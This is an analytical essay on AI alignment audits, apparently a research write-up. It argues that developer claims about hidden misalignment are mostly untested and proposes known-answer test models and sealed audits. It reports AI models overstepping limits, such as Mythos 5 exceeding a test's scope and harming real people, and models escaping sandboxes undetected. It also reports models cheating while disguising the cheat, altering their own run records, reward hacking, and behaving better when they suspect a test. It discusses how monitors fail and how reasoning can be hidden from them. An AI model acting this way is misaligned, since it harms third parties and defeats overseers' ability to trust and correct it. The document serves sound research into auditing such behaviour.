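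The differences persisted after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with positive documents chose it 9% of the time. But the model with extra documents about misaligned AI now did better than the unfiltered one, so an auditor who had found those documents in the corpus and predicted a worse assistant would have been wrong.

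Pairs like these could settle cause claims about broad kinds of pretraining text, such as the claim that stories about rogue AI make models less aligned. They could also test forecasts of what removing a kind of text will do. They are less suited to claims about single documents, whose effects would be too small to measure this way. A filtered model can't settle an absence claim with certainty, because a filter may miss some relevant text and a model can acquire a behaviour from other sources.

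Tice and colleagues both altered the data and wrote the questions, so their results show that the data had an effect but not that an auditor could have discovered it. A blind version would instead give auditors the models without saying how their training differed. Tools that subtract one model's activations from another's might work poorly on models pretrained separately, since the same concept may have a different direction in each. Models that share a checkpoint and differ only in midtraining would avoid this problem and cost less to train. Tice and colleagues found that adding the positive documents only during midtraining, the last tenth of base training, gave most of the benefit.

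Even full pretraining is affordable at this scale. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, which would cost around $40,000 at the hourly rate implied by Ettinger and colleagues' estimate for Olmo 3. Eight runs on each of two versions of the data would cost about $640,000.

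## Published audit claims that remain untested

Developers make similar claims about their commercial models, for which nobody has an independent answer key. Many appear in *system cards*, which describe a developer's tests of a new model, and in risk reports, which use such evidence to estimate how dangerous the developer's models are. A claim counts as untested here if nobody has tried its method on models that have known answers and resemble the audited model in relevant ways. An untested claim may well be true, and developers have some good reasons to trust their audits.

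### What developers claim

Most of the claims below are about Anthropic's Claude models, because Anthropic has published a long series of these documents. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". A model is misaligned if it acts on aims that its developer did not intend. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes the finding "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals". A second, longer *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument into eight numbered claims.

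Since June 2026, Anthropic has released its most capable models in two forms: Fable, for general use, and Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards, for vetted partners. It published a *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and a *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. Version 5.2 followed in November. OpenAI audits its models too. It runs fixed tests, monitors models during training and internal use, and sends auditing agents to look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

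The table sorts the main claims into five kinds. The claim about causes comes from the older Claude 4 system card, in which Anthropic traced some of the model's hallucinations to fictional scenarios in its training data.

| Claim | Evidence offered | Nearest test with a known answer | What that test left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden objective: "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" (Anthropic, August) | Earlier models, adversarial training experiments, the training process, an alignment assessment | Audit of three saboteurs and two benign models | Trained concealment, reinforcement learning, saboteurs that recognise an audit |
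| Suspicion of a test: "significant, and not always verbalized" (Anthropic, June) | Automated monitoring of activations | Game of finding models that deliberately underperform | Suspicion that nobody planted, and whether activations reveal it |
| Reading thoughts: "it is aware that these actions are transgressive" (Anthropic, June) | Interpretability analyses | Natural language autoencoders on the Haiku model and in CHIVE | Frontier scale, thoughts with a known content |
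| Cause: fictional scenarios led Claude 4 to hallucinate | Tracing the hallucinations to those scenarios | Retraining OLMo models on edited post-training data | Frontier scale, causes in pretraining |
| Low overall risk: "low rather than very low" (Anthropic, September) | The alignment evidence above, plus safeguards and monitoring | None for the argument as a whole | How errors in the separate parts combine |

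The first three rows matter most because developers use the first to justify releasing a model, and the second and third affect how much anyone can trust the first.

### Ruling out hidden misalignment

In its August report, Anthropic makes separate claims about two kinds of hidden misalignment. It considers severe misalignment that shows up in most situations ("pervasive") very unlikely. For misalignment that appears only in certain situations ("context-dependent"), it claims only that the expected harm is low, so such misalignment may still exist. This kind is harder to audit for because the auditor may never create the situation that triggers it, a problem Anthropic lists among its limitations.

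Anthropic gives four arguments for its claim about pervasive misalignment. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each lead it to conclude that such misalignment is "unlikely". Its experience with deliberately adversarial training and its review of how it trained these particular models each lead it to conclude "somewhat unlikely". No single argument supports "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on combining them.

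How much the assessment can add depends on its miss rate. Let p be the probability of hidden misalignment before an audit, m the audit's miss rate and f its false-alarm rate. If the audit finds nothing, the probability becomes

p·m / ( p·m + (1 − p)(1 − f) )

Suppose the prior probability that a model is misaligned, p, is 5% and the audit's false-alarm rate, f, is zero. A clean audit lowers the probability of misalignment to 0.5% if the audit misses 10% of misaligned models, but only to 3.2% if it misses 63%. Anthropic's audit of saboteurs caught three out of three, which is consistent with either miss rate. Until someone tests the audit on many more misaligned models, most of the confidence that a model is aligned has to come from the other three arguments.

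Those arguments add support beyond the audit only if they could still hold when the audit is wrong. Confidence in earlier Claude models presumably rests partly on earlier audits. If the old and new audits miss the same problems, two of the four arguments would fail together.

The argument from adversarial training is more independent. In February, Anthropic cited the difficulty of producing "coherently or subtly misaligned research models" as one of its reasons for considering the risk low. If researchers who try to make such a model usually fail, ordinary training is less likely to make one by accident. This is reasonable, but a subtly misaligned model is also the hardest case for an audit, and if researchers can't build one, they can't measure how often an audit would miss it.

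Anthropic has other reasons for trusting its audits. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with Claude Mythos Preview, covers both monitoring of the training data and attempts to defeat the company's monitoring of reinforcement learning. It also considers "Goodharting", the danger that a test stops being informative because training has taught the model to pass it. For the June card, Anthropic reviewed training data, ran an automated behavioural audit, tested whether the model could keep a password secret, and included results from two outside organisations. An error in one of these checks would not necessarily affect the others.

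An incident in July 2026 provided an unplanned check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Mythos 5's hacking skills on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Fable 5 has.

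This doesn't refute the June assessment. Anthropic had already warned that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. But in September the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The summary of the June card had also used the word "low", so the labels don't reliably show how much the company's view changed. *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post about the August report, notes that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the AISI incident when it published the report.

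Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents produced one of the few absence claims that can be partly checked against known cases. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had found them by having an agent search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found all four known cases and no others of similar severity.

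The second search found all four known cases, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 53% on its miss rate. All four came from evaluations built by the same partner, so the search might be worse at finding incidents that look different. Still, Anthropic published the first search's failure and had known cases to test the second search against, while most claims of absence come with neither.

### Signals that a model suspects a test

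An audit can also miss misalignment because the model behaves better when it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports on the institute's tests of models before release. In one of these tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

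Anthropic also measures suspicion from inside the model. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools' readouts connect the suspicion to a specific choice or action. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from the November card, in which 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% is compatible with AISI's 96% because AISI counted every run in which the model considered the possibility that it was being evaluated, while Anthropic counted only those in which this seemed to affect a choice. The two also used different scenarios.

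Neither percentage measures how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. cheema's main complaint is that the November card offers little or no estimate of this. The quantity an auditor needs is

effect = P(misbehaves | does not suspect a test) − P(misbehaves | suspects a test)

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, made a rough attempt at measuring something close to it. The researcher used a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and the author calls it very tentative. The line might also work as a hint to behave well, whether or not the model already suspected a test.

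Suppose, though, that the effect really is that large, and a model misbehaves 34% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and 7% of the time when it does. An audit in which it suspects a test 43% of the time will measure a rate of about 22%, and an audit in which it does so 96% of the time will measure about 8%. The rate in ordinary use could be 34% in both cases. To correct the result, an auditor needs to know both how often the model suspects a test and how much that suspicion changes its behaviour, and the size of the change may differ between behaviours.

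One way to estimate the effect of a model's suspicion that it is being tested is to suppress that suspicion. For the June card, Anthropic inhibited Mythos 5's internal representations of evaluation awareness. It also steered the model against "grader awareness", meaning attention to how something will score its work, and found that this changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. Such interventions are better evidence than only reading the representations, because they test whether the representations affect behaviour. But steering can have side effects. On AuditBench, steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, so a model whose suspicion is suppressed may not behave like one that never suspected a test.

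A known-answer test would need a model that behaves badly only when it does not suspect it is being tested. The saboteur audit did not include one. AISI evaluated ten detection methods in the game with deliberately underperforming models. That game comes closer, but its answer key recorded which models were underperforming, not when a model suspected it was being tested, so it can't validate a tool meant to detect suspicion.

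Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers replayed AISI's July incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. A validated measure of how strongly models suspect they are being tested, and how that suspicion affects their behaviour, could help settle the question.

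A model's stated suspicion that it is being tested may not be the real reason for its behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They saw similar results in models from other developers. They therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, since the suspicion may have produced it.

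### Reading a model's reasoning and activations

Developers and outside testers learn a lot from a model's written reasoning, but AISI's results suggest that it is becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

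Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at keeping content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out in normal use. A clean written record therefore rules out less than it used to, because a model can do more of the work without writing it down.

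AISI also tested monitors that see only a model's actions. In the weakest of its simulated sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a model can do), 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. According to 凤凰网, these figures exclude refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. Undetected escapes therefore made up about 0.36 × 0.45 = 16% of all its runs. Comparing attempts alone could exaggerate the difference between models if Mythos 5.2 tended to refuse the harder escapes. Monitors still caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions, and AISI considers monitoring useful.

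The developers' own reports are consistent with the general trend. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reports a significant decline in how well monitors can follow GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. OpenAI's agents have also tried to alter their own run records, but their reasoning was still transparent at the time.

Testers can at least check how well a monitor interprets written reasoning when the right answer is known. In one kind of test in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, researchers make a controlled change to an agent's environment, then check whether a monitor can tell from the agent's written reasoning why its behaviour changed. The researchers know the answer because they made the change. However, the test covers causes in the environment, not a hidden objective, which would be in the model's weights.

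Claims about activations have weaker support. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an example from April. An early version of the model accidentally saw a task's answers in a database. It submitted the leaked value but widened the stated margin of error so the result would not look suspiciously precise. Features for avoiding suspicion were active at the time, and a tool that turns activations into sentences described them as "generating a strategic response to cheat while maintaining plausible deniability".

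That description is probably right, but someone who read only the transcript could easily reach the same conclusion from the leaked value and the widened margin. To measure what the tool added, a tester would have to compare its conclusions with those of a reader who had only the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues made that comparison with CHIVE on two much smaller models and found that a natural language autoencoder didn't help.

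Natural language autoencoders are trained with a reconstruction step that acts as a built-in check, but a description can contain false details and still allow a good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the tool on the Haiku model, where the answer was known, but that answer was a lasting objective described in many documents. A description of a passing thought during a task is a different kind of claim and is harder to check.

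Activation oracles and the Jacobian lens have also been tested on cases with known answers, but the results depended heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour. In the Lottery experiments, oracles did much worse when the quirk was part of the original post-training, which is closer to the case of a behaviour that arose during a frontier model's own training. There is also no reference model for a frontier model that differs only in the suspected trait. Anthropic can compare its models with earlier versions, but those differ in a great many ways.

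The June claim that Mythos 5 "is aware" of its transgressions needs even more evidence. A model that is breaking a rule has text about the rule and its own actions in its context. Features related to rule-breaking might be active because of that text alone, just as Pando's autoencoder features mostly described the car and not the decision rule. To judge whether "aware" is justified, a tester would want to check whether the same features stay inactive when the model takes a permitted action in similar circumstances, and whether suppressing them changes what the model does.

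According to the same third-party summary, Anthropic was "fairly confident" from such evidence that the early version of Mythos Preview was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. That conclusion is also based on behaviour. The final version did not show the same severe misconduct.

### What outsiders can still check

Outsiders can't repeat most of these audits, and claims about causes are the hardest for them to check. To test whether the fictional scenarios made Claude 4 hallucinate, someone would have to retrain the model without them. If the invented details closely match the scenarios, a single source is plausible, and removing it might work as well as it did for refusals in OLMo 2. A vaguer behaviour, such as a tendency to agree with users, could have a cause spread too widely through the training data for any removal test to find. Only Anthropic has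 the data needed to check, which it describes in its June card as a "proprietary mix" of public information, other datasets and text generated by models.

Developers who release their weights don't always disclose much more. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 pretraining requirements from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.2 requirements on average, and the 14 open-source ones met 16.1. Even the best open-weight release met only 10, while the worst open-source release met 14. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because the researchers used the availability of data and code to sort releases into the two groups.

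In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose 6 times and stayed the same 7 times. DeepSeek's score, for example, dropped from 6 to 3 over its later releases. Llama's developer named the data sources for Llama 1 and the proportion of each, but gave only broader descriptions for later versions, so an auditor who relied on the first report to understand a newer Llama could easily be wrong about its data.

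Although OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 each met 17 requirements, OLMo 3 met three new ones and no longer met three others, including a full account of the models it depended on. None of the 41 releases met the requirement on overlap between training data and test questions, though some developers reported overlap for particular benchmarks. All 14 open-source releases provided training code and enough data to make replication possible, while none of the 27 open-weight releases did. Claims about pretraining can therefore be tested by retraining, in principle, only for the open-source releases.

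These scores measure documentation, so a lower score doesn't mean a developer changed its practices or withdrew an earlier report. A language model drafted the scores. Both researchers checked every one, but the second worked from the first's records, so there is no independent measure of their agreement. The study also excludes post-training, where many of the behaviours auditors care about seem to arise.

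For closed models, the main alternative is review by an outsider to whom the developer gives access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published two reviews of Anthropic's August report, based on very different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who see only a report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't measure how often the underlying tools fail.

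Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Independent commentators are in an even weaker position to check such claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 remains low, but describes the judgements behind Anthropic's risk categories as ultimately a matter of "vibes".

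## Test models that would check the remaining claims

Most of the published claims remain untested because nobody has built models that have known answers and resemble the audited models closely enough. Researchers could now build many such models from open training pipelines, but the results would mean little unless the tests followed some rules that most existing auditing games have not.

### Rules for a fair test

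Every altered model needs a *clean twin*, trained the same way on the same amount of data but without the change. Testers should report the false-alarm rate on these twins along with the detection rate. Auditors should not know how many of the models the tester altered. If they know that half were altered, they can rank the models by how suspicious they look and flag the top half, without deciding whether any one model was altered. To prevent this, the tester can draw the share of altered models at random for each audit, say between 10% and 90%. Other auditors should work on the same models with the same budget of time and queries, but with black-box tools only.

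Benign models can be as hard to classify as altered ones. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that the auditors in the sandbagging game classified only one of five models correctly. Only two of the five were underperforming on purpose, so at least two of the four errors were on benign models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* acknowledges that ten models and a single team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates, and that a team can't repeat a game and stay blind. Measuring detection rates therefore requires automated auditors, with people repeating a sample of the audits.

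In *differential auditing*, the auditor receives an altered model and its unaltered twin and has to identify the altered one. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team trained two similar models, one of them on data containing a hidden harmful behaviour, and another team tried to identify the harmful model. On convolutional networks, which are simpler than language models, methods based on adversarial attacks were right every time when the auditors had hints. On language models, standard methods worked only after the auditors received hints about the kind of behaviour.

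This format makes comparisons sensitive, but an auditor who knows that exactly one model in each pair is harmful will be right half the time by guessing, and can never wrongly flag a pair of clean models because the test has none. Adding pairs in which both models are clean, or both altered, would fix this. The twin also gives model-diffing tools an exact reference model, which auditors of frontier models don't have, so testers should run single-model audits as well.

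Altered models should also pass basic health checks. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 studies that used model organisms. All of them measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none fully measured whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation.

### How many models a test needs

If an audit catches all n altered models, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is

p = 0.05^(1/n)

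An audit with a lower true rate than this would catch all n less than 5% of the time.

| Altered models, all caught | Lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

The first row applies to Anthropic's audit of three saboteurs. An audit would have to catch 59 out of 59 saboteurs to support a catch rate above 95%. The same calculation applies to false alarms, so an audit that flags none of 59 clean twins probably has a false-alarm rate below 5%.

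Requiring a perfect score is harsh, because an audit that catches 99% of altered models would catch all 59 only 55% of the time. The tester can allow one miss with 93 models, or two with 124, and still support the claim that the audit catches more than 95% of altered models. An audit that catches 99% would pass these larger tests 76% and 87% of the time, respectively.

Testers also need to decide in advance what would refute a claim. Suppose a developer claims that its audit catches at least 95% of misaligned models, and a tester tries it on 60 misaligned models. Zero misses would support the claim, one to six would be inconclusive, and seven or more would refute it. The developer has to state a rate first, because no number of misses can contradict a claim that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely".

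These numbers assume that the results are independent, which they won't be if many models share a behaviour. Suppose 60 models cover 12 behaviours, with five models each, and that results for models with the same behaviour have a correlation of 0.5. The 60 models then carry about as much information as

60 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) = 20

independent ones, and a perfect score supports a detection rate of only about 86%. To estimate an overall rate, it is therefore better to plant 60 different behaviours once each.

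### What the training would cost

Published figures for Olmo 3 are enough to estimate the cost of most of these models. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version at 7,700 tokens per second per GPU and the 32-billion-parameter version at 1,960. They also report the length of several post-training runs on the larger model. The table uses their price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Run | GPU-hours | Cost |
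|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO | 16 | $32 |
| OLMo 2 1B, midtraining on 50 billion tokens | 360 | $730 |
| Olmo 3 7B, short reinforcement learning run | 18 | $35 |
| Olmo 3 7B, DPO | 290 | $590 |
| Olmo 3 7B, supervised finetuning (SFT) | 2,300 | $4,700 |
| Olmo 3 7B, 100 billion tokens of pretraining or midtraining | 3,600 | $7,200 |
| Olmo 3 7B, all of pretraining | 214,000 | $428,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B, DPO | 1,150 | $2,300 |
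| Olmo 3 32B, SFT | 9,200 | $18,400 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, extended reinforcement learning | 113,000 | $226,000 |

The SFT and DPO figures for the 7B model are estimates that assume it trains faster than the 32B model by the same factor in post-training as in pretraining. The midtraining figure for the 1B model is based on *LinMix* (2026), in which a model of that size trained on 32 billion tokens in 233 GPU-hours. The figure for the short reinforcement learning run comes from *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), in which one method took about 18 GPU-hours to train Olmo 3 7B Instruct on three small datasets.

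The experiments reported in *LinMix* used about 34,000 GPU-hours, but the whole project used about 51,000, including preliminary work and failed jobs. A tester should therefore add about half to any compute estimate based on final runs, and then budget for staff and the audits.

Some funding exists on this scale. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* (2026) offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for methods of detecting deceptive behaviour, with a deadline in May. AISI's Alignment Project asks for ways to produce model organisms to serve as testbeds for reward hacking. It has made its first 60 grants, and AISI says total support has reached £27 million. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in finetuning credits for safety research on open-weight models.

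### One behaviour planted at every stage

Most existing model organisms are made by adding a behaviour to a finished model. Results on them support claims about real models only if a tool that finds the added behaviour would also find it if ordinary training had produced it. Szablewski and colleagues cast doubt on this assumption with their integrated and distilled models, but they changed only the DPO stage of the original training.

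A fuller test would plant ten behaviours in Olmo 3 7B in six ways: in the last 100 billion tokens of pretraining, in midtraining, in SFT, in DPO, in reinforcement learning, and by finetuning the finished model. After each change, the tester would rerun all later stages on the published data. Later training will probably weaken behaviours planted early, so the tester would have to adjust the amount of planted data until all six finished models show a behaviour about equally often. Szablewski and colleagues also suggest training versions at several matched rates, because they could not separate the effect of a behaviour's frequency from the effect of the behaviour itself.

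A model altered during pretraining would cost about $23,000, because every later stage has to be run afterwards. A model altered in midtraining would cost about $16,000, one altered in SFT about $5,000, and the others less than $1,000 each. The 60 altered models and 60 twins would cost about $900,000 in total, using the short reinforcement learning run instead of the full one. This excludes any trial runs to match the rates. Using a 1-billion-parameter model would reduce the total to roughly a fifth.

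The tester would compare each tool's detection rate across the six versions, along with its false-alarm rate on their twins. If a tool caught 9 of the 10 behaviours added to finished models but only 3 of the 10 planted in midtraining, its score on the first group would clearly not carry over to the second. A fall from 9 to 6 could be due to chance. If tools did equally well at every stage, that would count against Szablewski and colleagues' expectation that behaviours planted earlier are harder to find.

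### Behaviours learned through reinforcement learning

Anthropic's test with saboteurs did not include a model that had become misaligned through reinforcement learning. Flawed rewards could plausibly cause such misalignment by accident, so an audit that rules out hidden misalignment ought to catch these models.

Two groups have already built much of what a test would need. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained Olmo 3 models and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models on coding problems that a model could pass by cheating. They also trained comparison models with the loopholes closed. With a prompt that described the loopholes but prohibited using them, all four models still learned to cheat in most settings.

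The effect on other behaviour was inconsistent. In one scenario, a model could frame a colleague for an offence to expand its own role. Two runs of Olmo 3 7B that differed only in their random seed did this in 65% and 39% of tests. A comparison model that never had a chance to cheat also drifted slightly towards misalignment. Testers therefore have to measure each finished model and write the answer key from the results, rather than assume that every model trained with a loophole is misaligned or that every comparison model is free of misalignment.

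Jose and Stastny (2026) published a smaller environment in *Shallow Beliefs*, with 103 coding problems whose tests are deliberately wrong, plus a version with the loopholes closed. They trained Llama 3.3 70B five times with the same settings, and its average misalignment score ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. The resulting models are useful for a test because they differ in misalignment by amounts that nobody chose in advance.

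Telling a model about a loophole is still artificial. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a better source of loopholes, a real training run during which the developers made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments. Two public environments had leaked information: SWE-Gym exposed the correct solution in a project's version history, and SWE-rebench V2 revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback. A tester could undo one of these fixes, then train a model in the broken environment and its twin in the repaired one.

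With the short run from the table, 60 pairs of 7B models would cost about $4,300. Learning to cheat may take ten times as long, which would raise the cost to $43,000. The tester would measure cheating and other misconduct in new scenarios, keep the results private, and compare them with the auditors' reports. If the audit missed seven or more of 60 models with confirmed misconduct, that would refute a claim that it catches at least 95% of such models, no matter how well it had done on planted saboteurs.

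### Causes spread thinly over the data

Rosser and Lee failed to remove most of OLMo's behaviours by filtering, and could not tell whether their methods had picked the wrong examples or whether no small set of examples was responsible. A test in which the examples that caused the behaviour are already known could distinguish these explanations, and so check claims that a particular set of data caused a behaviour.

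Thinly spread causes can arise by accident. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a small open testbed for reward hacking, 1.2% of the finetuning data contained hacks that a frontier model had written without anyone asking for them. A tester could imitate this by scattering differently worded examples of a behaviour over about 1% of OLMo's DPO data and recording which they are. The next step is to retrain after removing as many examples as 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the planted number, with neutral ones put in their place. At each dose, the tester would choose the examples in three ways: at random, with the attribution method, and from the answer key. If b is the expression rate after retraining, the method's score at a given dose is

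(b_random − b_method) / (b_random − b_key)

Suppose the rate is 40% after random removal, 30% after removing the examples the method picked, and 10% after removing planted ones. The method has then achieved a third of the possible reduction.

The four doses and three ways of choosing give 12 edited versions of the data, and the unedited set makes 13. With eight seeds each, the 104 runs would cost about $3,300 with OLMo 2 1B or $61,000 with Olmo 3 7B. The same test in pretraining is affordable only with very small models. *LinMix* put the training of an OLMo 2 model with 100 million parameters at 1.7 GPU-hours, so 104 runs would cost about $350. However, a model of that size is too small for most behaviours of interest.

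If removing the examples that an auditor blames reduces the behaviour no more than removing random examples does, while removing the planted ones does reduce it, the auditor's claim is wrong. The behaviour might instead survive until nearly all the planted examples are gone, even when the tester uses the answer key to choose which to remove. In that case, no small set of examples was necessary for the behaviour, and a poor result is little evidence about how well the method ranks examples.

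### Natural faults with confirmed causes

Researchers have already confirmed the causes of a few faults in OLMo by retraining. For example, OLMo 2 readily complies with harmful requests that include a formatting instruction, and OLMo 3 tends to give in when users object to correct answers. Auditors could receive the original model or one retrained without the fault, in random order, and have to say what is wrong with it and which data were responsible. This would test whether tools that succeed on planted behaviours also succeed on natural ones.

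The known cases are too few, and they may be in an auditing agent's training data. A tester would have to find new faults by comparing checkpoints, confirm their causes, and keep them unpublished until the audit is over. Each attempt to confirm a cause in Olmo 3 7B would cost about $9,400, with eight DPO runs on the original data and eight on the edited data. Many attempts will fail. If one in four succeeds, as with the narrow behaviours that Bhalla and colleagues tried to remove, each confirmed fault would cost about $38,000, and a set of 20 would cost about $750,000.

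Such a set would favour faults with a concentrated cause, because these are the easiest to confirm. The tester should also include some faults that can only be removed by changing labels or answers, and should score auditors separately on finding a fault and on naming its cause. If a tool catches most planted behaviours but does no better than black-box questioning on natural faults that appear as often as the planted ones, its score on planted behaviours doesn't predict how well it will do on natural faults.

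### Models that suspect a test

Developers claim they can read a model's activations to detect when it suspects a test without saying so, and can reduce that suspicion by steering. To check this, a tester needs to know when the model suspects a test, which is hard to establish if the suspicion arose naturally but possible if it was planted.

The tester could train a model on synthetic documents stating that an invented company, say Norvane Systems, appears only in safety evaluations. The tester would then train it to behave well when the name is present and misbehave when it is absent, without mentioning the name in its reasoning. One twin would learn the same fact about Norvane but behave the same way with or without the name. A second twin would learn from its documents that Norvane appears only in files from Canadian offices. If a tool gives the second twin suspicion scores as high as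 the original model's, it is detecting the name rather than a suspicion of being tested.

The cue should be invented because synthetic documents steered later behaviour predictably when they introduced a new association, but not when they had to override an old one. Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, and it came to describe hacking favourably, even under challenge. Yet after it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models trained without those documents. A planted belief may still be shallower than real suspicion, so success here would be weaker evidence than failure.

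The tests would measure how well a tool separates conversations with the cue from those without it, and whether steering away from suspicion returns misbehaviour to the model's known rate without the cue. If a model misbehaves 30% of the time without the cue and 5% with it, steering with the cue present should bring the rate back to about 30%. If the rate stays near 5%, or if steering raises the rate in the twin whose behaviour doesn't depend on the cue, that would refute the claim that steering reveals ordinary behaviour. Finetuning Olmo 3 7B on 25,000 examples, about 1% of its SFT data, would cost roughly $50, so 60 models with two twins each would cost about $8,500.

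### Sealed audits of closed developers

Open models can't settle claims about a closed model's data, but a *sealed audit* would let an outside body check such claims without publishing the data. To test Anthropic's claim that fictional scenarios made Claude 4 hallucinate, the company would first tell the outside body which documents it blames and how much it expects the hallucination rate to fall without them. For each of several retraining runs, the outside body would randomly choose whether to remove those documents or an equal amount of unrelated text. One team at the company would train the models, and auditors who don't know what was removed from each would measure the hallucinations. The outside body would reveal what was removed only after the measurements were complete. If removing the scenarios lowered the rate no more than removing the unrelated text, the runs would not support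 Anthropic's explanation, and a precise enough estimate would refute it.

The same arrangement could test absence claims if the outside body chose some runs in which to plant a behaviour. *CleanScore* (2026), which describes audits of whether models were trained on benchmark questions, offers a partial precedent for the procedure. Its researchers registered most of their studies before training began, deliberately trained models on some of the questions, and left others out as a control. They have also registered a larger audit but have not yet run it. The questions for that audit are already frozen and hashed so that nobody can change them unnoticed.

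The compute needed depends on how far back the retraining has to start. One SFT run and one DPO run of Olmo 3 32B used about 10,400 GPU-hours, or 0.75% of the 1.38 million GPU-hours in its 56 days on 1,024 GPUs. If a closed developer's proportions were similar, ten such reruns would add about 7.5% to the compute used to train a model, and 120 would nearly double it. Frontier developers may use a larger share of their compute for reinforcement learning, so the reruns could add much more. A sealed audit would therefore have to use a handful of full-size models. With five altered and five clean models, the chance of classifying all ten correctly by coin flips is only 1 in 1,024, but catching all five altered models would show only that the detection rate is probably at least 55%. Such a test can show that an audit works better than guessing on full-size models, while larger sets of small models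 can be used to measure how reliable it is.

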